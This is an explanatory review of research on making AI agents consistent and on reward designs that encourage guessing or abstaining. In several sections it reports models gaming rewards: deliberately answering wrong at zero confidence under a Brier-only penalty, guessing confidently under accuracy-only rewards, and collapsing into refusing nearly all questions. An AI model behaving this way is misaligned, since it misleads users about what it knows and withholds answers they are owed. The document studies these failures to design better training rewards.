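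Agents can apparently become more consistent through training without losing their rarer approaches. Losing them would push pass@k at large $k$ below that of the original model, and most of the evidence on agents shows no such drop. Milletarì and Kundu found higher pass^k after reinforcement learning and no significant change in pass@20. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents beat their base models as the number of attempts grows. This result held for GRPO and for two algorithms that give finer-grained feedback, and for models from more than one family. However, the models were small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one of the test environments, FrozenLake, is a toy grid world.

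Training for a particular metric also doesn't guarantee the best score on it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method, MaxRL, with PKPO set to optimise pass@16. MaxRL scored higher on pass@16, with a larger lead on hard competition mathematics. It also beat REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that optimises average success, on that measure.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) explains the difference between pass@k and MaxRL in terms of moments of the success rates. Pass@k depends on a single moment, here the average over tasks of $(1-p)^k$, while MaxRL combines several. The derivatives in the table show which improvements raise each target most, but training also has to find those improvements from a limited number of noisy attempts.

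A literal pass^4 reward would make that search difficult because it would reward a set of four attempts only if all four passed. For the weak task, 624 in 625 sets would receive no reward. Developers can raise consistency more easily if they know where runs of the same task diverge.

### Where repeated runs come apart

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 realistic tool-use tasks that 22 models each attempted three times. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded on every run, 65.0% failed on every run and 22.5% had mixed results. The mixed pairs allow a comparison of successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task.

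For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Successful runs overlapped with this list slightly more than failed runs, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was undetectable halfway through a run and clear only after three quarters. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-overlap third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

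Lee concludes that drift from the usual path causes failure, but the timing is also consistent with the drift being a response to earlier problems. An agent whose work has already gone wrong may try unusual tools to fix it. If so, training an agent to stay on the usual path would suppress a symptom of failure and perhaps also prevent recovery.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks and compared the runs. The sequence of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, but the arguments passed to the tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. Where the sequence was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it varied. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to correctness, which makes sense if most of it is rewording of search queries or messages.

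Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared within the first two steps, while Lee found a slow drift. The two findings may be compatible, because Yagubyan's tasks needed only a few calls, Toolathlon's needed about 20 on average, and the first difference may not be the one that matters. The more useful finding for training is that much variation is harmless. If a reward penalised every difference, some training would be wasted on making agents phrase their messages identically.

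### Consistency from better examples

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) changed only the examples that a model imitates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 59,000 recordings of another model working in a terminal, cutting the recordings off at different lengths. Each fine-tuned model then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench eight times.

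Longer examples helped up to a point. Extending the cutoff from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens raised the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111 and the number of tasks solved all eight times from 2 to 6. At 16,000 tokens, the number of successful attempts was nearly unchanged at 110, but the number of tasks solved at least once fell from 29 to 26. Successful runs also took more steps, possibly because the model had learned to continue longer than necessary.

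The researchers then tried a selective method. They first trained on all recordings up to 8,000 tokens. Next they had this model score the later part of each long recording by how probable it found the recorded actions, and continued training only on part of the ranking, up to 16,000 tokens. These are the results when they kept the most probable 75% and the least probable 75%:

| | All recordings, one stage | Most probable 75% | Least probable 75% |
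|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 110 | 126 | 114 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| Tasks solved in 6 or more of 8 attempts | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Tasks solved in all 8 attempts | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Training with the most probable recordings improved repeatability over one-stage training but didn't change the number of tasks solved at least once. Part of that gain could come from the extra training in the second stage. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because both selections had the same amount of training and shared two thirds of their recordings. Compared with the unfamiliar examples, the familiar ones produced more repeat successes but four fewer tasks solved at least once.

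This resembles the competition between pass^k and pass@k, although no reward was involved. Familiar recordings gave more successful attempts in all six comparisons at different lengths and proportions, but unfamiliar ones gave wider coverage in only four. Dang and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly evaluating the trained models, so the margins don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

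### Consistency from the cost of failure

Training an agent to maximize its ordinary average reward can also make it steadier if the reward reflects how bad each failure was. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next business up the chain. Deliveries arrive late, and each business pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't fill.

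Copies of the model Qwen-3 4B played all four roles in 30 supply-chain games, each lasting 25 weeks with the same customer demand. The average total cost was 1,585, but the worst game cost 2,847. Small differences in one agent's orders changed the stock and backlogs that the others faced, and the spread grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory.

Long and colleagues tried voting, having the model produce 10 or even 100 candidate orders for each decision and using the most common one, but the games still varied substantially and included extreme orders. They conclude that the model lacked a sound ordering policy, so more samples mostly reproduced the same poor reasoning.

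They then trained the model with GRPO on games with randomly generated demand. The reward for each order was the negative of that agent's costs from that week to the end of the game. On the standard game, the results changed as follows:

| Over 30 games | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 1,585 | 952 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 26% | 13% |
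| Cost of the worst game | 2,847 | 1,353 |

After training, the worst game cost less than the average game had before, even though the reward did not explicitly include consistency. The reward penalizes an excessive order that leaves a warehouse full for ten weeks in proportion to the damage, whereas a pass/fail reward would treat it like any other failure. This probably explains much of the effect, though the experiment did not include a pass/fail version for comparison.

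Steadiness also depended on how the agents learned. The successful version trained one model on the experience of all four roles. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, order variation fell only mildly and the extreme orders remained. The shared model's best reward also used each agent's own costs, so pooling the experience seems to have made the difference. A single company could pool experience this way, but four independent firms might not be willing to.

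### Consistency as a reward in itself

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong et al., 2026) rewards agreement between runs directly. It starts two runs from the same point in a conversation and compares the agent's actions turn by turn. Each turn scores 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the case is unclear. The total, which gives later turns less weight, measures how far the runs diverge. A small neural network learns to predict this total from the conversation so far, and GRPO then rewards low predictions, whether or not the agent completes the task.

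The main measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an agent's progress score divided by its mean. It fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop, from 0.90 to 0.44, was for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark. Final progress on the tasks rose in all eight combinations.

In the eighth combination, the 7-billion-parameter model on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, variation rose from 0.78 to 0.89. The researchers traced this to one task on which the agent failed more often after training. The reward had reinforced failure on that task, and the agent's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The results there became less spread out, but the mean fell faster than the standard deviation, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean rose.

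The evaluation could easily have missed other such cases because it used only eight test tasks per benchmark, each run eight times. Abichandani and colleagues also kept only tasks on which every model in the comparison made some progress, so they would have excluded any task that training had caused a model to fail every time.

Other results also suggest that agreement between runs can increase without a matching increase in success. On ToolSandbox, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on single attempts fell from 29.7% to 25.0% (from 19 to 16 of 64 runs), even as its average progress rose slightly. The drop in success is small enough to be chance. On τ²-bench, ordinary fine-tuning on successful examples raised the same model's success rate from 11.2% to 25.0%, while the consistency reward raised it only to 12.5%.

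Combining agreement with correctness is the obvious remedy, but it did not work here. When the researchers added a reward for progress on the task, variation rose from 0.28 with agreement alone to as much as 0.42. They suspect that progress came too rarely and too late in each run to be a useful signal. They also argue that training avoided the trivial solution, an agent that always fails in the same way, because it started from a fairly competent model and stayed close to it. That is plausible for short training runs, but developers can't rely on it in longer ones.

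### MiniMax's failed shortcut to generality

An agent that performs consistently in one setup may still fail in another. The version of M2 that did well on benchmarks but failed in a different scaffold came from a plan to train on more and more kinds of tools, starting with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser. MiniMax's theory was that an agent trained on enough tools would handle unfamiliar ones.

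After the failure, the team concluded that it had been varying only one of the things that change between users. It lists five:

- the available tools and their descriptions
- the system prompt, which sets the agent's role and rules
- the user's request
- the environment, such as files, code and online services
- the responses that tools return at each step

MiniMax then built a data pipeline to train the model to remain stable when any of these changes, at any point in a task. In internal tests with obscure scaffolds that the team had hardly considered during development, M2 did better than expected. MiniMax gives no scores for these tests and doesn't separate the effects of the five kinds of variation. Its account is good evidence that more tools alone were not enough, since the company had no reason to invent that failure, but it is weaker evidence that the new data solved the problem.

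M2 also uses what MiniMax calls interleaved thinking. It can reason again after every tool result, so it can notice an error message and change course, whereas a standard reasoning model makes a plan at the start and then acts on it. MiniMax credits interleaved thinking with keeping the model on track in long tasks and helping it handle surprises.

But interleaved thinking depends on the scaffold keeping M2's earlier reasoning, which serves as the model's memory. Many scaffolds delete this reasoning between turns because simpler models don't need it, and MiniMax attributes many user complaints about M2's performance to this. So although the technique protects the agent from some differences between setups, it also makes performance depend on users knowing to keep the full history.

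MiniMax's other response was to train in many scaffolds. In an account of the later M2.1 model, MiniMax (2026) describes its reinforcement-learning system, Forge. Engineers connect a scaffold by writing four functions, which prepare a task, run the agent, process the result and calculate the reward. Forge keeps the agent separate from the machinery that runs and updates the model. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, this allows training even with "black-box" agents, which Forge can reach only through an interface, with no access to their internal workings. In principle, the model can then train in the software that customers use.

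MiniMax says that tool calls introduce outside noise that makes some training attempts extreme, so it filters out attempts with anomalous statistics to keep the updates stable. Some of those attempts may contain disturbances that the agent will meet in use, so filtering them out may work against the goal of steady results. The company says M2.1 remains stable across scaffolds but publishes no figures for each scaffold in that account.

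### Comparing the agent's choices across interfaces

Controlled evidence exists for a narrower problem, changes to the names and lists of tools. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) report results for AgentLM-7B, a model fine-tuned on recordings of agents. The model shops on a simulated website through two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" cut its average reward from 78.9 to 5.5.

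Ordinary training does not penalise this weakness. If the weather tool is always called "forecast", a model that reads the tool's description and a model that only recognises its name make the same calls and earn the same reward. Training on varied interfaces removes some of these shortcuts but still scores each interface separately, so a model can do well on every variant it sees in training and still rely on a cue that fails on a new one.

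The method in *One Task, Many Interfaces* adds a comparison between interfaces. It first replaces all tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01" and keeps the descriptions. It then makes an altered copy of the tool list, with new labels and a new order. It also gives each tool in the copy an inferior duplicate, such as one described as deprecated or slow. Because software made the copy, the method can match each original tool to its counterpart.

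Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model chooses action $a$ with the neutral list, and $P'(a)$ the probability that it chooses the corresponding action with the altered list. An action here is either a call to a particular tool or a reply without a call. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the disagreement:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\,\|\,P)=\sum_a P'(a)\log\frac{P'(a)}{P(a)}.$$

If the model calls the forecast tool with probability 0.9 in both cases and otherwise replies directly, the divergence is 0. If the probability drops to 0.6 with the altered list, the divergence is 0.31. Training minimises

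$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescore}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rollout}},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty takes an existing response, changes the tool labels throughout, and compares the model's probabilities at each decision. The second lets the model respond afresh to each list and compares its average choices. This matters when the altered list contains new tools, because then the model ought to reason differently.

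The penalties are part of the loss, not the reward, so an attempt can't earn a higher reward by agreeing on a wrong call. Tajdini and colleagues also have the penalties pull choices under the altered list towards those under the neutral list, never the reverse. Otherwise a model could reduce its disagreement by choosing as badly under the neutral list as under the altered one. The consistency reward of Abichandani and colleagues had neither protection. A large enough penalty could still outweigh the task, but the grade for each attempt still depends on whether its calls are right.

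The researchers tested two small Qwen models on 2,501 single-turn requests from a function-calling benchmark. They used 13 kinds of change that had not appeared in training, such as typos in the request, misleading extra tools, and cheaper or faster equivalents of the correct tool. The table gives accuracy on the unchanged tool lists and the average accuracy under these changes:

| Training and tool names | Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
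|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, original names | 63.7% | 33.9% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| GRPO, original names | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Same GRPO model, neutral labels | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| GRPO on varied interfaces, neutral labels | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| The same with the consistency penalties | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's score under both conditions, but its score rose more under the unchanged condition, so the gap between the two scores widened from 29.8 to 32.7 points. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen a gain of almost ten points and missed the wider gap.

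Under changed conditions, the full method scored 15.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO for the smaller model and 4.3 points higher for the larger one. Most of this gain came from the neutral labels and the varied training data, while the consistency penalties added 1.9 and 1.0 points. The penalties helped most clearly where the researchers had added cheaper or faster tools, with gains of between 2.1 and 2.7 points. The other differences were within the margin of error. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so even the clearer gains could partly reflect chance variation in training.

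Some of those gains also depend on what the test counts as correct. In one version, the user expresses no preference about cost or speed and only asks the agent to describe the available tools, yet the agent must choose the cheaper or faster one to be marked correct. An agent that picks the familiar tool might still serve that user well.

How the training data varied mattered more than the penalties. When the researchers replaced the twins and the shuffling with a single near-duplicate tool, the smaller model learned to choose tools by their position in the list. Its accuracy was 70.8% when the correct tool came first and 16.5% when the costlier equivalent did. MiniMax had made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it varied the tools but little else in the setup.

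After consistency training, AgentLM-7B scored 81.0 on the shopping task with neutral labels and 76.0 with the synonyms it had failed on before. Its reward fell to zero when the researchers swapped the names so that "click" performed a search. The method therefore still needs run-time software to replace the real names before they reach the model.

Consistency training did less well on the longer tasks in τ²-bench. The larger Qwen model trained this way had the smallest gap between unchanged and changed interfaces, but the model trained with ordinary GRPO and the original names earned a higher reward on the unchanged interface and under every group of changes. Users of the ordinary GRPO model would see a bigger drop when their tools changed, but would still get better service than users of the consistency-trained model.

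## Rewards for correct answers and the incentive to guess

An agent that can do nine kinds of task but not a tenth still serves its owner well if it hands the tenth back, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model with probability $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $q$ for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know". Answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above zero, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

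### The case against accuracy-only grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this incentive to guess to explain why models still produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In one example, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When only correct answers count, a random date still scores higher on average than abstaining, because it is right about once in 365 times.

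*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) argues that learning to predict text creates a statistical pressure towards plausible errors, and that accuracy-based evaluations then reward unwarranted guessing. The paper proposes changing the grading so that models lose points for errors but not for abstaining, and stating the penalty in the question.

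Group-based reinforcement learning adds to the incentive to guess. If even one attempt in a group is correct, the abstentions in that group score below the average, and training makes them rarer. A group with no correct attempt provides no signal, so training never makes abstaining more likely.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that greater accuracy alone won't eliminate hallucinations, because some questions are unanswerable for any model, but that a model can always abstain. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, agree that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. They object to penalizing wrong answers during training, however, because a model can respond by refusing everything. Models may also guess because they can't tell what they don't know, which would limit how much better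 incentives could help.

### What a penalty for errors changes

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. Answering beats abstaining when

$$q-(1-q)L>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L=1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $L=4$, the threshold is 80%, and with $L=9$, it is 90%. Che and colleagues credit the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970.

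On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. The table gives the expected results of three policies. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Benchmark score | Precision | Points with $L=1$ | Points with $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
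| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 62% | 62% | 24 | −90 |
| Abstain on the 40 hard questions | 54 | 6 | 54% | 90% | 48 | 30 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining on the hard questions gives up 8 correct answers and avoids 32 wrong ones. This is better for the user if a wrong answer harms them more than a quarter as much as a correct one helps. Someone collecting ideas, who can dismiss a bad one at a glance, might reasonably prefer that the agent guess. But a developer who chooses checkpoints by benchmark score will choose the guessing policy for all users.

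Leading models have had results much like those in the first row. According to the blog Live in the Future, the independent firm Artificial Analysis measured 57% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, the highest recorded there when the model came out in April 2026. When the model didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten. If that rate covers every question it failed to answer correctly, it gave about 38 wrong answers and 5 abstentions per 100 questions. Earlier results on the benchmark were worse. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models had a negative score with $L=1$, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

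### TruthRL and the fixed penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models with this reward at $L=1$. An abstention scores above its group's average when wrong answers in the group outnumber correct ones, and below it when the reverse is true. The reward therefore encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

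The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. In some runs the model also received retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order:

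| Model and setting | Before training | Accuracy-only reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Llama, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

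The accuracy-only runs support the guessing argument. Abstention almost disappeared, and in the setting without documents, Llama's correct answers rose by 4.6 points while its wrong answers rose by 10.2. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show only the rise in correct answers.

The share of correct answers was 5.7 to 10.3 points lower with TruthRL than with accuracy-only training, but the share of wrong answers was 28.9 to 57.7 points lower. Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL raised the share of correct answers only for Llama with documents. Much of the abstention was appropriate, at least in that setting. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the accuracy-only version answered nearly all of them wrong.

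Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *CalibraRL* when they reran both rewards with retrieved documents on three question sets. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, their scores imply an average of 54% correct and 46% wrong with the accuracy-only reward, against 42% correct, 20% wrong and 38% abstentions with TruthRL. Their own method penalises confident errors more heavily and rewards abstaining more when most other attempts at the same question failed. For Qwen, it produced slightly more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. For Llama, it cut both correct and wrong answers by 6 points, so its higher precision there came from answering less often.

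The training reward for abstaining also sets the threshold for answering. With +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, an abstention reward of $r$ makes answering worthwhile when the probability of being correct, $q$, exceeds $(1+r)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and abstention on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They conclude that 0 is best, but they also score abstentions as 0 in evaluation, which favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention were worth 0.5 to the user, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2.

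The learned caution carried over fairly well to mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama trained with TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. Llama did far worse when it was instead fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. It then abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems and solved 2.4%.

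### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also answer every question during training and report how confident it is. Software or the user can then discard answers below whatever confidence the job requires. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), by Damani and colleagues, trains for this by adding the Brier penalty to the reward for correctness:

$$R=y-(y-c)^2,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $c$ the stated confidence, as before. A correct answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. A wrong answer at 10% confidence earns −0.01, so admitted guesses are cheap.

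For any $q$, the model maximises its expected reward by stating $c=q$. That reward is $q-q(1-q)=q^2$, which rises with $q$, so the model also gains by getting more questions right. The Brier penalty alone does not reliably reward accuracy. Under it, a model that states $c=q$ has an expected reward of $-q(1-q)$, which is −0.21 at $q=0.3$, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible reward.

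Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit this. Under the Brier penalty alone, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They then restored the reward for correctness but doubled the Brier penalty. An honest model now expects $q(2q-1)$, which is negative when $q$ is below one half, so it should fail on purpose only where it would probably fail anyway. On a version of the HotpotQA question set with some source texts removed, the accuracies were:

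| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with the RLCR penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with twice that penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

As the theory predicts, the proportional loss was greatest on hard questions. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the effect varied between datasets. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems and hardly changed it on another.

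Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They require that

- $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases,
- stating the true probability maximises the expected reward,
- the expected reward of an honest model never falls as its chance of being right increases.

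Given the first two conditions, the third can be checked at a single confidence level. An honest model's expected reward is $qf(q)+(1-q)g(q)$, and its slope is $f(q)-g(q)$. This difference never decreases as confidence rises, so it is enough to check that a correct answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model may report. RLCR meets this condition because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. The doubled penalty does not, because at zero confidence the reward is −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

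RLCR only just passes this test, and its incentive to improve on hard questions is weak. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under plain correctness but only 0.0075 under RLCR. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the penalty, and they give it twice the weight in their own experiments. When Tan and colleagues tested RLCR's reward on the maths set DeepMath, accuracy was 1.4 to 2.1 points lower than with correctness alone, a small gap that could be due to chance.

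### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty suits only one kind of user. A doctor may want answers that are right nine times in ten, while a quiz player may accept far lower accuracy. With explicit confidence targets, the user states a target $p$ in the prompt, and training sets the penalty for a wrong answer to $L=p/(1-p)$. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when $q$ exceeds $p$.

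Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier attempt to train a model to answer only when its confidence meets a stated target, produced a model that ignored the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and 12 are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at a target of 90%, but after GRPO's rescaling, every correct attempt has a value of 1.73 and every wrong one −0.58 at either target. The size of the penalty affects these values only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

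Che and colleagues found a related distortion. When a model abstains so often that a group contains at most one answer, the normalised update for that answer depends on whether it was right and not on $L$, which moves the effective threshold to 50%. A developer who sets $L=4$ to enforce an 80% threshold would then be training the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right.

He and colleagues removed the division, which restored the signal but let the largest penalties dominate training. To control this, they multiplied all the rewards at a given target by $(1-p)^b$ and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1. At a target of 90%, the rewards for correct and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. The threshold stays the same because the ratio between the two rewards doesn't change.

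In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base were trained on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions and tested on eight benchmarks of maths, science and factual knowledge. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested. These figures imply that correct answers fell from roughly 55% to 41% of all questions, and wrong answers from 26% to 10%.

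For comparison, the team retrained the same models with an ordinary 0/1 reward and with RLCR. The table pools results from the eight benchmarks. "Accuracy" is the share of questions the model answers correctly when it has to answer all of them. "Shortfall" is how far precision falls below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 90%. For the net score, a correct answer scores $1-p$, a wrong answer $-p$ and an abstention 0.

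| Model and reward | Accuracy | Shortfall (points) | Net score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 0/1 reward | 58.2% | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4B, confidence targets | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30B, 0/1 reward | 64.0% | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30B, confidence targets | 64.1% | 0.1 | 0.261 |

Neither method reduced accuracy much when the model had to answer, so these models give fewer correct answers mainly because they abstain. RLCR's abstention rate depends on the confidence cutoff the user sets.

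The smaller RLCR model's shortfall of 9.0 points looks like an artefact. The shortfall is identical on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, where the model solves 93% of problems without abstaining and so should meet every target. The model probably never stated 90% confidence, and the metric counted the empty set of answers as 0% correct. Net score is probably the better guide. On that measure, RLCR scores higher than confidence targets at the smaller model size but lower at the larger one.

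Both methods did badly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the smaller model could answer fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, and its precision averaged 38 points below the user's confidence target. Its net score was negative, so refusing every question would have scored better. RLCR's net score was also negative, as were both methods' scores with the larger model. The training questions came from maths and HotpotQA, so training on more factual questions might help. But the result supports the suspicion that, even when training strongly favours abstaining, a model guesses partly because it can't identify the questions it can't answer.

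### When the model stops answering

In the earlier example with $L=4$, the best policy is to answer only the 60 easy questions and earn 30 points, but training may never produce it. On average, answering an easy question gains 0.5 points and answering a hard one loses 3. If the model's tendency to answer is largely shared across all questions, the 40 hard ones lower it with a total weight of 120 while the easy ones raise it with a total weight of 30, so the model starts refusing both kinds.

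Che and colleagues show why a model that has almost stopped answering may not start again. If the model answers with probability $a$, the updates to its tendency to answer are proportional to $a(1-a)$. When $a$ has fallen to 0.001, the updates are about a thousandth of the size of the reward difference that drives them. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should push the model back towards answering, but the effect of the penalty shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen from −0.9 to 0, so the training curve shows steady improvement.

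The proof requires three conditions: answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer, and the model must sometimes abstain during training. The researchers produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

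In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65. The design favoured collapse because each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in ordinary prose.

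In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in a more ordinary setup. They trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know". Before training, when the models could not abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5% correctly.

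| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained on nearly every question once the threshold exceeded its average accuracy, which is when answering everything starts to score worse than abstaining. Qwen's average accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and it never stopped answering in this way. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the pattern fits the first of the three conditions well.

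The opposite failure also occurred on open-ended maths problems. Granite abstained on 0.03% of them before training, so its attempts contained almost no abstentions to reinforce. Training with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but afterwards it never abstained.

Che and colleagues reconcile their theory with TruthRL's success by noting that its penalty for a wrong answer is only 1 and that answering every question in its training data may not have lost points. The second explanation doesn't seem to fit Qwen without documents. The version trained only for accuracy got just 35% of CRAG questions right, so answering everything would have lost points, yet the TruthRL version still answered about a third of the questions. Perhaps the model could already tell easy questions from hard ones well enough to avoid being pushed toward abstaining on all of them.

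Their remedy is to require the model to answer every question during training, as RLCR does, and to apply the confidence threshold only when the model is used. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered after thresholding from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A separate component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work equally well.

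### Agents have more choices than answering

The incentive to guess also applies to agents, because it depends only on the reward. Rufus-Air's search reward penalised giving no answer more than a wrong one, so an agent would score higher by submitting something, even with no chance of being right.

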